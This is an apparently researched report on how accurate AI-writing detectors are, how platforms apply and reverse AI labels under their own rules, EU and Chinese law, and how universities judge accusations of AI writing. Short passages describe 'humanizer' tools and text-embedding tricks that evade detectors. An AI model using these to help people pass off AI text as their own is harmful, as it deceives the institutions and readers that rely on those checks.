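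Jabarian and Imas capped the rate of wrongful flags at as little as 0.01%, and Pangram still missed only about 1% of the output of most models. However, a sample of 1,992 human passages is too small to verify a rate that low. If a detector makes no errors on *n* human texts, its true rate of wrongful flags could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. That upper limit is 0.15% for 1,992 passages and 1.5% for the 200 human texts in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), on which neither Pangram nor GPTZero made an error.

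### New models

A larger and more recent test is much more reassuring about false positives. Desai and colleagues combined 37,575 documents from 24 public datasets and gave them to Pangram 4.1 and to general-purpose AI models, which received only a simple prompt. They measured accuracy on the 36,427 documents that every model answered. Of 9,687 English texts reliably known to be human-written, Pangram flagged none and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. One author works for Pangram, which calls for some caution, but bias towards the company's product is less likely because a competing method also scored well.

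No errors in 9,687 texts means a true error rate of at most about 0.03%. Even at that upper limit, and with only 1% AI use, the university's 10,000 essays would produce 97 correct flags and 3 wrong ones. That is well above the 91% threshold and just below the 98% one. Much of the base-rate objection to detectors assumes an error rate of 1% or more, so it is much weaker if the best current figures hold for the texts in question.

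Nakajima and Mizuno, who are independent of the company, found a similarly low rate. They sent Pangram 5,000 abstracts published in the journal *PNAS* between 2009 and 2018, and it flagged one. Pangram did far worse when they had 23 language models released between 2023 and 2026 rewrite abstracts from the same journal. It labelled 6.5% of the GPT-5 rewrites as fully human, and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. Each model first reduced a human abstract to its key points and then wrote it out again, so the text kept a person's ideas. That probably makes it harder to detect than the fully AI-written texts in the other test. The company has since retired version 3.3.2, the one they tested.

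A flag from a detector with few false positives and many misses is strong evidence of AI use, but a clean result is only weak evidence against it. If AI rewrote 10% of a journal's abstracts and the detector misses 79.8% of those, a clean result lowers the probability that AI rewrote an abstract only from 10% to about 8%, so it is unlikely to settle an accusation against an author.

The misses did not grow steadily as models got newer. Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors, with cutoffs set for 1% false positives, and those trained only on a company's past models could usually detect text from its next one. For Meta's models, though, the detection rate fell from 99% to 3.8% when Muse-Glimmer was released. Detectors trained on the newest OpenAI models also missed nearly all of GPT-4's rewrites. An accuracy figure should therefore include a date and a list of the models it is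 based on, and an institution should retest detectors on both new and older models after each major release.

### Edited, disguised and short texts

The discussion so far has treated every text as either human-written or AI-written. Many institutions allow students and authors to polish their own prose with AI, and for those institutions a flag on permitted polishing is a false positive.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 306 originals from 2013 to 2015. After Gemini polished those same abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. When Gemini wrote new abstracts from the articles, Pangram flagged 97% and GPTZero 84%.

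Suppose, for illustration, that a university checks 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 1,000, students used AI to polish 2,000 with permission, and the rest are untouched. At Pangram's rates, it would flag 970 of the AI-written essays and 1,280 of the polished ones, so only 43% of its flags would point to misconduct, even though it never flagged an untouched essay. Karr and colleagues tried cutoffs between 0.4 and 0.6, and none separated the groups well. They call the polishing "light", but they prompted Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. A university that forbids such rewriting would regard most of the flags as correct.

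The results for abstracts from 2023 to 2025 are harder to interpret. Pangram flagged 14.9% of them overall, with rates of 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. Karr and colleagues advise institutions to expect higher rates outside the sciences. However, Pangram flagged none of the older theology abstracts, so the field's style can hardly be the whole explanation, and some of the recent authors probably used AI.

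Detectors often offer a third verdict, "mixed", which seems suited to edited work. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts as AI use. An institution that caps its false positive rate using "AI" verdicts should not then punish people for "mixed" ones. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title after tests that included both Pangram and GPTZero.

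People who want to hide AI use can run the text through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites it to evade detection. After Karr and colleagues' AI rewrites went through one called Undetectable AI, each detector classified more than 96% of them as human. In the 2025 audit, Pangram withstood a different humanizer, StealthGPT, but GPTZero missed about half or more of the disguised passages in most genres. Rewriting by hand seems to hide less. In a June 2026 study described in NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), Pangram identified AI use in 37 of 40 papers that a person had reworked from AI text. Detectors are thus most likely to miss the people who try hardest to deceive, and frequently flagging honest polishing does not make up for that.

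Short texts give a detector less evidence. On passages under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas measured false positive rates of up to 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero, both on restaurant reviews. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* advises against screening single sentences, bullet-point lists and formulaic writing such as instruction manuals.

Testing a long text in pieces can change the verdict and raises the chance of a false flag. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist deBoer describes a 300-word passage that Pangram judged entirely AI-written when tested alone and entirely human when tested within its 5,000-word essay. Someone who tests thirty passages separately, each with a 1% false positive rate, has about a 26% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. The institution should therefore decide in advance whether to test whole submissions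 or sections, and apply the cap to the entire procedure. Testing only whole submissions can miss AI passages, since deBoer also got some through by placing them inside longer human texts.

### Second-language writers

The best-known evidence of bias is a 2023 study in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by Chinese students and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) recounts that the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays and 5.1% of the Americans'. The suspected cause was that the detectors flagged predictable wording, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a follow-up in which ChatGPT improved the word choice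 of the Chinese students' essays, and the detectors then flagged far fewer of them.

Later tests do not support applying the 2023 figures to current detectors. Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison in Czech with three kinds of detector, one of them commercial, and found no systematic bias. Second-language Czech was less predictable than native Czech because grammatical errors outweighed the smaller vocabulary. This may not hold for English, whose word endings are simpler and so easier to get right. For English, *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) recounts a finding by Turnitin itself, which sells detection software to universities, that the gap was significant only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. The same paper notes that claims of a similar bias against autistic writers rested on anecdotes.

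*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used a much larger sample of 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers, each paired with a version edited by a native speaker. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 freely available detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Editing lowered MAGE's rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25.2% to 31.6%. One author works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. The study has no comparison group of native speakers and no commercial detectors, so it is stronger evidence that many free detectors are unreliable than that they are biased against non-native speakers. A low false positive rate is also not enough, because a detector can have one and still miss most AI text. The free detector Binoculars flagged almost none of these manuscripts, but it missed more than two-thirds of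 the rewrites by each model that Nakajima and Mizuno tested.

The blog post *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) cites a check of 150 articles published in the *Pan African Review* before 2024. Pangram flagged none of them, which counts against the theory that it mistakes careful, formal African English for AI writing. The result is still consistent with a false positive rate of up to 2%.

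None of these studies compares native and second-language writers of English on the best detectors of late 2026. A university can test a detector on essays its second-language students wrote before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. To support a 0.1% cap on false flags, it would need about 3,000 such essays with none flagged, while 300 would support only a 1% cap.

### People as judges

An institution that distrusts detectors may prefer to have people examine the item. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier tested how well this works by asking each of 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages as authentic or AI-generated. According to the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), overall accuracy was slightly but significantly below chance. It was at chance for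 images and audio and below it for video and text. Legal training gave no advantage. Participants were most confident about the type of material they classified least accurately, so a judge's confidence is not a reliable sign that the judge is right.

Participants also leaned toward accepting synthetic images and audio as genuine and toward dismissing genuine video and text as fake. Dismissing genuine text as fake is the more dangerous error for someone accused of using AI to write an essay.

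Accuracy depends on the items tested, and 28 items cannot represent all synthetic media. People did somewhat better in the larger image experiment that Shen and colleagues cite. But *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), which collected 2,318 judgments of news articles from 1,054 people, likewise found that ordinary readers could not reliably tell machine-written articles from human ones. Practice may help. Jabarian and Imas acknowledge studies in which experienced people successfully recognised AI text, but they consider such experts too scarce for mass screening.

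Many policies require a reviewer to confirm a detector's flag before anyone acts on it. These results suggest that if the reviewer only rereads the essay, this step adds little beyond the appearance of a check, and knowing about the flag may sway the reviewer's judgment. The reviewer needs evidence the detector did not have, such as drafts or a conversation with the student.

### When several detectors agree

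Agreement among several detectors adds little if they make the same mistakes, and measurements show that they often do. In the 2023 study, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 19.8% of the Chinese students' essays. If their errors had been independent, their average false positive rate of 61.3% would have led all seven to flag at most 3.3% of the essays.

Detectors built on the same idea can agree almost perfectly and still be wrong. Park and colleagues tested four that rely on how predictable each word is. Each flagged at least 99.8% of the manuscripts from before ChatGPT as AI-written, so all four must have agreed in wrongly flagging more than 99% of them. Detectors can also agree in missing AI text. After Undetectable AI had rewritten Karr and colleagues' texts, Pangram and GPTZero must both have judged more than 90% of the AI rewrites to be human.

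Asking a chatbot to confirm a detector's result has the same weakness. Desai and colleagues found that different AI models largely cited the same passages and features when explaining their verdicts on a text. All of them will probably flag the work of a writer whose natural style has those features.

Flagging a text whenever any one of several detectors flags it can raise the false positive rate. Nakajima and Mizuno applied this rule to 23 detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1%, and together they flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. Independent errors would have produced about 21%, so the errors overlapped, but the combined rate was still about twelve times that of a single detector. An accuser who tries one detector after another until one gives a positive result is applying the same rule, usually without mentioning the negative results. An adjudicator should ask for every result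 and set the cap on false positives for the whole combination.

### Whether a score should ever decide a case

Karr and colleagues conclude that a detector score should never be the only evidence of misconduct. NPR reports that the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, has compared the atmosphere detectors create to "witch hunts". One reason not to rely on a score alone is that the accused cannot check it. A plagiarism checker points to the copied source, while a detector usually gives only a verdict and a number. The AI models that Desai and colleagues tested do give reasons, but these are features of style, such as hedged assertions, and an author cannot disprove reasons of that kind.

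A more serious objection is that errors aren't spread randomly across people. In about fifteen minutes, DeBoer wrote a hundred words that Pangram judged, with high confidence, to be entirely AI-written. He did it on purpose, but he argues that some people naturally write that way. Even if the average false positive rate were one in 10,000, such a person might be flagged repeatedly, and each new flag would look like further proof.

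Whitcomb takes the opposite view, arguing that passing off AI writing as one's own is fraud and that Pangram can detect it. Measurements support this position. On long, unedited English prose, the best detectors now make far fewer errors than ordinary readers, and refusing to use them leaves the decision to people who may do no better than chance. Some critics have moved toward this view. In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, Requarth withdraws his earlier claim that detection is useful only for estimating AI use across populations, though he still distrusts company-reported error rates in real-world use.

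The two sides are partly answering different questions. A recently tested detector deserves more trust than a reader's impression on whether a model produced the wording of a long text, and its score could reasonably decide something low-stakes and reversible, such as a label. But the score does not show whether a student broke a rule that permits some AI help. Even Pangram, which advertises a false positive rate of one in 10,000, tells teachers to begin by asking the student about AI use, since the student may be able to produce a revision history.

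The hardest case is a student who denies everything and has no drafts, at a university that forbids all AI writing. Suppose the detector has a false positive rate of 0.03%, the upper limit, and a detection rate of 97%, and the university treats a wrongful penalty as fifty times as bad as a missed case. If 10% of the class used AI, the probability that a flagged student did is about 99.7%, which is high enough to justify failing the student. If 1% did, the probability is about 97%, which is too low. The same essay with the same score would lead to opposite results because of what the student's classmates did. A platform sorting millions of posts can accept that, but a university has to justify its decision to one student, so it should require some evidence about that student before it imposes the penalty.

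## How platforms decide and reverse AI labels

A platform that hosts millions of posts cannot question every author, so it relies mostly on marks in the file, the uploader's declaration and automated detection. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) surveyed what 40 popular social media platforms publish about AI content. Only 27 had explicit rules on it, while the other 13 relied on their general rules. Half of the platforms came from an earlier study of content moderation and half from a list of the 1,000 most popular websites. Between April and June 2025, the team collected 2,518 web pages that mentioned AI. Two researchers independently picked out the passages about AI content on the platforms, which produced a final set of 431.

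The survey covers only published rules, so it doesn't show how well platforms follow them. Some of the rules have probably changed since, and one of the survey's nine authors works for Google, which owns YouTube. Gaps in the rules still matter because a user who wants to challenge a label has to start from what the platform has published.

### From upload to label

Suppose the newspaper's picture editor posts the retouched photograph of the ship. The platform's software first looks for marks in the file. Nine platforms in the survey, including Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, said they read signals such as Content Credentials. If the edit in Gemini left such a record, the platform may label the post without further inquiry.

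The metadata that many services rely on to label AI content is often lost. In *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, Mantzarlis (2025) found that saving an AI-generated video to his laptop and uploading it to a different platform removed this metadata, as did cropping. He concluded that platforms seem to accept missing much of the AI content made elsewhere and leave users to disclose it. The lack of a label is therefore poor evidence that a person made a post.

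Some platforms may also require the editor to declare the AI use. Of the 40 platforms, 14 had rules or recommendations on disclosure. OnlyFans and Pixabay wanted all AI content declared. Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Vimeo and YouTube focused mainly on realistic media that could mislead viewers, and YouTube exempted AI used for "production assistance". DeviantArt, Medium and Pixiv, which host creative work, focused more on how much of the work a person had made.

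The platforms also defined AI content differently. TikTok's definition covered anything that machine learning had "generated or modified", including the retouched ship, while Pixiv's excluded the ship because it covered only work in which AI carried out all or most of the production. An editor could therefore honestly give different answers about the same picture on the two sites.

If the file has no marks and the editor declares nothing, a classifier may still flag the picture. Five platforms described using one: Facebook, Instagram, Medium, Pinterest and Threads. Only Medium described having people review positive results. A classifier's result is an estimate and weaker evidence than a signed record, so a platform that uses the same label for both overstates the estimate.

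The published rules of some of the main services in spring 2025 were as follows:

| Platform | What the uploader must declare | What can trigger an automatic label | Route for contesting a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram | Realistic AI media, except images | Marks in the file, or a classifier | None described |
| YouTube | Realistic AI media | Marks in the file | None described |
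| TikTok | Realistic AI media | Marks in the file | None described |
| Vimeo | Realistic AI media | Automated detection, still in development | Appeal |
| Pinterest | Nothing | Marks in the file, or a classifier | Appeal |
| LinkedIn | Nothing | Marks in the file | None described |
| X | Nothing | Automated detection, method not described | None described |

SoundCloud, the only music service in the survey, had no rule on AI labels, but it made uploaders responsible for having the right to post anything an AI tool produced for them. Other music services had begun labelling by then or did so soon afterwards. Deezer started tagging albums in June 2025 using its own detector, and Spotify announced in September 2025 that it would support an industry standard for declaring AI use in a song's credits. A musician can use recording sessions and project files to contest a detector's tag, while a wrong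 credit may only need a correction from the record label or distributor that supplied it.

### When the label claims more than the file

A label can be wrong even if the software read the file correctly. In May 2024 Meta began adding "Made with AI" to posts on Facebook and Instagram, largely based on marks in the files. Photographers soon complained that the label was appearing on real photographs, including some they had only retouched with AI-assisted tools. The marks in the retouched photographs accurately recorded a small edit, but Meta labeled the whole picture as made with AI.

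Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info" in July 2024. In September it moved the label into the post's menu for content that people had only edited with AI. TechSpot reports that the new label also drew complaints that it was too vague or too easy to miss.

The new wording is harder to call false because it is so vague. It spares photographers an unfair accusation, but viewers can't tell from it whether AI adjusted the lighting or generated the scene. Separate labels for AI-edited and AI-generated media, like the separate terms in the IPTC's list, would have corrected the error and preserved that distinction. They would also have given photographers a specific claim to dispute.

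Anyone contesting such a label should first check the uploaded file's metadata. If an editing program recorded the use of an AI tool, arguing that the detector made a mistake will probably fail, and it is better to argue that the label misdescribes a minor edit. If there is no such record, the camera's original file and the sequence of edits are the main evidence.

### Labels that Meta failed to add

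Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body the company set up to review its content decisions, has mostly pressed for more labelling. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts but not its policy recommendations.

In 2026 the Oversight Board ruled on an AI-generated video presented as footage of damaged buildings in Haifa, Israel, during the 2025 conflict with Iran. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs new rules for AI-generated content* reports that the video had more than 700,000 views and that the account behind it posed as a news outlet but belonged to someone in the Philippines. Users reported the video, but Meta neither removed it nor gave it a "High Risk" AI label. The Board overturned Meta's decision to leave the video unlabelled and asked for a separate set of rules on AI-generated content (*Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*).

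The Board also wanted Meta to make more use of Content Credentials. According to TechSpot, the Board was concerned that Meta applied them inconsistently, even to content from its own AI tools. The complaint is serious because a company can mark its own output far more reliably than it can recognise anyone else's.

In an earlier decision about a misleading video of a protest, the Board agreed that Meta could leave the video up but held that it needed a "High-Risk" label. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* quotes the Board's reason, that the video was digitally altered and photorealistic, with a high risk of deceiving the public during a significant event, and questions why such a video should stay up at all. The Board's position is defensible if the label is prominent, since viewers can then see both the video and the warning, but a label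 added after most of the views does little good. The Board therefore recommended a separate fact-checking queue for content similar to what fact-checkers had already reviewed in the same market.

The high-risk label requires a judgment about deception as well as origin. Under that test, the picture of the sinking ship could need a warning and the retouched one would not, although Gemini edited both. But these two cases were about false negatives, so they offer little help to a photographer whose genuine picture carries an AI label.

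### Contesting a label on the platform

Gao and colleagues found two small groups of platforms that mentioned appeals. Reddit and X mentioned them when discussing the moderation of AI content that breaks ordinary rules, such as those against impersonation, but neither explained how it handles cases involving AI. Pinterest and Vimeo described an appeal for people whose human-made content has an AI label.

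Thirteen platforms said they label automatically. At the other 11, a user may still be able to use the general appeal form, since the lack of a published route does not prove that nobody will review the label. But the user would not know what evidence to send, who would review it or what standard of proof would apply. TikTok, Vimeo and YouTube also said that users cannot remove or override an AI label themselves. This is a reasonable safeguard against people hiding their AI use, but it makes independent review more necessary.

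A wrong label may also lead to penalties. Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Vimeo and YouTube said they could penalise users who repeatedly fail to disclose AI content. If a platform treats each detection as proof of a failure to disclose, a creator whose style or equipment regularly triggers false detections could accumulate violations without ever using AI. A successful appeal should therefore remove the label and erase the violation from the account's record.

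### Who must label under EU law

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and two of its duties matter most for online posts. Companies that provide generative AI systems must mark the output in machine-readable form. Deployers, who are people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority for more than personal purposes, must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

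Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that providers had until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output of systems on the market before August. The extension did not apply to the disclosure of deepfakes. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine for noncompliance at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

A platform that only hosts other people's posts has neither duty. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), hosts are not deployers, although the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve existing marks and labels. A private person also does not have to disclose a deepfake made and shared on social media for purely personal reasons, but someone who regularly earns money from such posts counts as professional.

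If the newspaper published the picture of the sinking ship, it would be responsible for disclosing the AI use, and the editor who wrote the prompt would not be a separate deployer. If a reader made the same picture for fun and posted it, Article 50 would not require anyone to put a visible label on it, but the company behind the image generator would still have to mark the file.

When a platform labels a user's post, it is usually applying its own rules. The Digital Services Act (DSA) also requires the largest platforms to reduce the systemic risks their services create. Article 35(1)(k) lists prominent markings on deceptive media among the possible measures. That provision covers media made with any tool, so a forgery made without AI could also qualify.

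The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) encourages signatories to let people report missing or incorrect labels on the signatories' own deepfakes and published text. Signatories must then review substantiated reports and remedy any breach of the disclosure duty without undue delay. The code also encourages platforms to build labelling tools into their upload forms. But Article 50 is aimed at missing disclosures, and an unnecessary label on a genuine photograph probably does not breach it, so the photographer has to rely on the DSA instead.

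### Whether a wrong label gives a right of complaint

The DSA entitles users of online platforms to a statement of reasons (Article 17), a complaint within the platform (Article 20), and a review by a certified outside dispute body (Article 21). Users must be able to file the internal complaint for free for at least six months, and the platform may not leave decisions on complaints entirely to automated systems.

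All three clearly apply if the platform removes a picture for breaking its rules. They less clearly apply to a label. A platform must give a statement of reasons when it restricts a post's visibility, a user's payments or a user's access to the service because the content is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. A label leaves the picture in place, so a platform could argue that it has restricted nothing.

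The European Commission's own database, however, shows that the Commission expects platforms to give reasons for at least some labels. Platforms have to submit their statements of reasons to this database, and its technical format, described in the Commission's *API and Schema*, includes "Labelled content" among the visibility restrictions, alongside removal and demotion. A database format is not a legal ruling, and the courts could read the act more narrowly.

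The same format allows only two grounds for a decision, illegal content and content incompatible with the platform's terms. This is the bigger obstacle for a wrongly labelled user. If a platform requires users to declare realistic AI video and adds a label because someone did not, it is enforcing its terms, and the user has a good case for all three remedies. But Meta's help pages, as Gao and colleagues quote them, did not require users to declare AI images and said that Meta would label them anyway if its systems detected them. A photographer who gets that label has not been accused of breaking any rule, so neither ground fits and the right to complain is doubtful, even though the label may be just as false and damaging.

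A user in this position can look for consequences beyond the label itself. Medium excluded fully AI-generated articles from its recommendations, according to Gao and colleagues, and six platforms limited earnings from AI content. A writer whose own essay loses recommendations or income because it was wrongly classified faces a restriction that the DSA clearly covers. The writer would do better to name that restriction first in the complaint and the label second.

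A label alone would not be an adequate statement of reasons. In a complaint about Instagram, the German civil rights organisation GFF points out that Article 17 requires the facts and circumstances behind a decision, in enough detail for the user to pursue the available remedies. For an AI label, the platform should at least disclose whether it relied on metadata, a watermark or a classifier. The Commission's format has room for this, with up to 5,000 characters for the facts and separate fields on automated detection and decision-making.

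Platforms produced about 3.8 billion of these statements in six months, according to the European Commission's count on the database's overview page in September 2026. At that volume, most explanations will have to be standard text, so users will often have to ask for the evidence in their own case.

### What outside reviewers have decided

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) gives an idea of how the outside route works. The centre is a certified dispute body that covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, and users pay nothing to submit a case. It does not take copyright or impersonation disputes. In those twelve months it received more than 24,000 disputes, found 12,400 eligible and issued about 10,300 decisions:

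| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Centre reviewed the content and upheld the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Centre reviewed the content and overturned the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Platform did not supply the content, so the user won by default | 7,378 | 72% |

The reversal rate is 59% in cases where the centre saw the content. Including default decisions raises it to 88%, but those decisions show only that the platform failed to cooperate. Most of them concerned suspended accounts, and the centre received the relevant content in fewer than 150 suspension cases.

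The reversal rate also varied with the type of dispute. Where the centre could review the content, it overturned 52% of decisions to remove a post and 63% of decisions to leave one up. People choose which decisions to challenge, and presumably pick the ones that look wrong, so these figures don't measure platforms' overall error rates. But they show that a user with a plausible case has a fair chance of winning if the reviewer can see the evidence.

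None of the published figures counts AI labels separately. Until March 2026 the centre took disputes about removed content, content left up, and suspended accounts or pages. It now also accepts disputes about restricted content, and gives warning screens and demotion as examples. It does not list AI labels, but one might qualify, especially if it came with a loss of reach.

The centre's decisions took 65 days on average, by which time most people who will ever see a post have probably seen it. This is too slow to support a platform's claim that a wrong label is a minor harm because users can get it removed quickly. The decisions are also non-binding, so a platform may ignore them even when the user wins. RTÉ reported that, up to the end of August 2025, Meta had carried out about half of the centre's decisions in the cases where it gave a response. The centre says it still does not receive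 consistent information on whether platforms comply.

Even so, the centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. Euronews (2026) reported a total of more than 30,000 from the centre's opening to May.

### China's grades of certainty

China puts the duty to label on the platforms themselves. Gao and colleagues describe its labelling rules as the only nationwide ones that strictly require labels on AI content of every kind in public online spaces. Under the measures that took effect on 1 September 2025, the wording of the platform's notice depends on the evidence:

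- If the file's metadata identifies it as AI-generated or synthetic, the notice states that it is.
- If the metadata has no such mark but the user declares AI use, the notice states that the content may be AI-generated or synthetic.
- If there is neither a mark nor a declaration but the platform detects a visible AI label or other traces of generation, the notice describes the content as suspected of being AI-generated or synthetic.

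This is clearly better than a single label for everything. It ranks the platform's own detection lowest, as Young and colleagues do in their order of checks, and warns viewers that the platform might be mistaken. The top of the ranking is less convincing, because metadata can be forged or describe a trivial edit, whereas a user who admits to using AI usually has no reason to lie. The grades also measure how sure the platform is that AI was involved, and don't distinguish a retouched photograph from an invented one.

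A "suspected" notice can still do harm. *AI Content Detection Systems Mislabel Human Work, Causing Academic and Personal Harm* (2026), a March 2026 entry in the OECD's incident database, describes people in China whose own papers and videos were classed as AI-generated by detection systems. Some faced academic penalties or lost access to digital services, and some made unnatural changes to their work to avoid another flag. The summary is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

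### Who had to prove what in Beijing

The Beijing Internet Court heard a case about the burden of proof when a platform wrongly flags a post as AI-generated. China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* includes a translation of the court's summary. A user named Tang had posted about 200 words of advice, including a suggestion to learn to drive during the holidays. The platform decided that the post contained undeclared AI-generated content, hid it and banned him for a day. His appeal to the platform failed, so he sued for breach of contract.

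The court accepted that the platform was entitled to check posts for AI. The platform had announced that users must label AI content, and that announcement was part of its agreement with them. The court also held that a user in Tang's position should normally produce some initial evidence of human authorship, such as a manuscript, an original or source files.

Tang had no drafts because he had written the text directly on the platform. The court considered it unreasonable to demand them and examined the platform's evidence instead. Because the platform both controlled the detection tool and judged its results, it had to give a reasonable explanation of why the tool had flagged this post.

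The platform could not do so. It supplied the official filing details for its algorithm, but the court could not confirm that they were relevant to the dispute. The platform had also used human reviewers, who expected human writing to show strong emotion. The court found this standard unpersuasive and without scientific basis. Practical advice about driving lessons gives a writer little reason to express emotion. The post was also short, which made it harder for a detector to judge.

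The court ordered the platform to restore the post and delete the violation from its records. The platform appealed but withdrew the appeal, so the judgment stood. In September 2025, the court published the case as one of eight "typical" cases on AI, which guide other Chinese courts but do not bind them.

The division of the burden is sensible because it asks each side for evidence it can reasonably be expected to have. A photographer with the camera's original file would still have to produce it, and a novelist would have to show drafts, so the ruling does not mean that a platform must always prove AI use before it acts. Once they had produced this material, or shown that none could exist, the platform would have to give reasons for its result that were specific to the item. Proof that it had registered its detector with the authorities would not be enough.

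## How universities, publishers and conferences judge accusations of AI writing

A university can investigate a disputed text far better than a platform can, because it knows the writer, has their earlier work and can question them in person. It can also do much more harm. A finding of misconduct may end a student's degree, and a foreign student who is expelled can lose the right to stay in the country.

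Students in England and Wales who lose their university's own appeal can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). OIA's *Casework note* puts the burden of proof on the university, sets the standard at the balance of probability and describes most of what a fair investigation needs. Anyone reviewing a finding can look through the case file for these signs of failure:

| Step | Signs that it went wrong |
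|---|---|
| Written allegation | The letter refers to "AI use" without naming the rule or the passages |
| Disclosure of the evidence | The student learned the score, the tool or the comparison texts at the hearing, or never |
| Drafts and version history | Nobody asked for them, or the decision ignores them |
| Interview | It took place months later, or nobody asked how the student had worked |
| Decision by someone other than the accuser | The decision repeats the accuser's report |
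| Reasons | The decision doesn't explain why the student's evidence failed or why a lighter penalty would not do |
| Appeal | The same person heard it, or the reply only restates the first decision |

### One essay at Adelphi University

Orion Newby, who has autism, enrolled at Adelphi, a private university in New York State, in August 2024 and joined a programme that gives students extra academic support. In November he handed in a world history essay after getting help from one of the programme's tutors. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero after Turnitin's detector gave it an AI score of 100%.

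According to Justice Marber's (2026) decision in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Oelze met Newby on 20 November and then reported him to Michael Lacombe, the university's academic integrity officer. Newby sent written objections the same day, with results from two other detectors that his parents had run. Both put the chance of AI authorship at 0%. On 3 December Lacombe told Newby that Oelze had "found you responsible" and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. Newby appealed on 5 December, and Lacombe rejected the appeal two days later.

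Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) notes that the university treated the punishment, a workshop, as "nondisciplinary". But a second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion, so the finding of a first offence mattered much more than the workshop.

### The allegation and the evidence behind it

Oelze accused Newby in a report of using Grammarly, a writing assistant, to produce the essay. Grammarly can fix a comma or write a paragraph, so a student can use it without letting it write anything. According to the report, Newby said that AI had not fabricated the essay but that he had used Grammarly. Marber doesn't mention anyone asking Newby which functions he had used. The Turnitin score could not show whether Grammarly had written any of the essay, because detectors often flag human prose that a tool has polished.

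The OIA advises universities to say whether they suspect the whole text or only part of it, and why. Newby would have had something to answer if he had been accused of using Grammarly to generate particular paragraphs.

The OIA published six case summaries in July 2025 under the title *AI and academic misconduct*. It upheld two of the complaints in full and one in part, rejected two, and settled the other. In one of the complaints it upheld, the student had used Grammarly, believing that the university allowed it because English was not their first language. The university showed the student none of its evidence before a viva (an oral examination about the coursework), and its reply to the student's appeal did not seriously address the point about Grammarly.

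Universities also hold back the texts they use for comparison. In the other complaint that the OIA upheld in full, a panel compared an autistic student's essay with their earlier work but did not share all of that material, so the student had no chance to explain why the essays differed. The student also pointed out that the same software had flagged one of their earlier essays, and that the university had then accepted they had not used AI. A panel should take such a history seriously, because it makes the second flag weaker evidence than the first. When the university reconsidered the case, it found no misconduct.

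### Drafts and invented references

The OIA recommends explicitly asking students for notes and drafts. In the complaint that the OIA upheld in part, the university did not do this, as its own procedures required. In other cases, students volunteer the material and nobody engages with it. One postgraduate, whose essay cited works that do not exist, sent in the sources they had really used and earlier versions of the essay. The university relied heavily on the false references and gave no reasons for rejecting the student's evidence. It offered to reconsider after the OIA raised concerns about this.

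A reference to a nonexistent work is better evidence than a detector score because both sides can check it, but it is easy to read too much into it. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) describes a marketing student at the University of Groningen, in the Netherlands, who admitted at once that ChatGPT had put errors into his thesis. He said he had asked it to reorganise his existing reference list, and he could produce an earlier version without the errors. The examination board found fraud anyway. Three works cited in the main text were missing from the list, and the board took them for AI inventions as well.

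The case reached the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for education disputes. The judge searched for the three works himself, found a suitable source for each with the right author and year, and cleared the student. The board could have run the same simple search before accusing the student of fraud.

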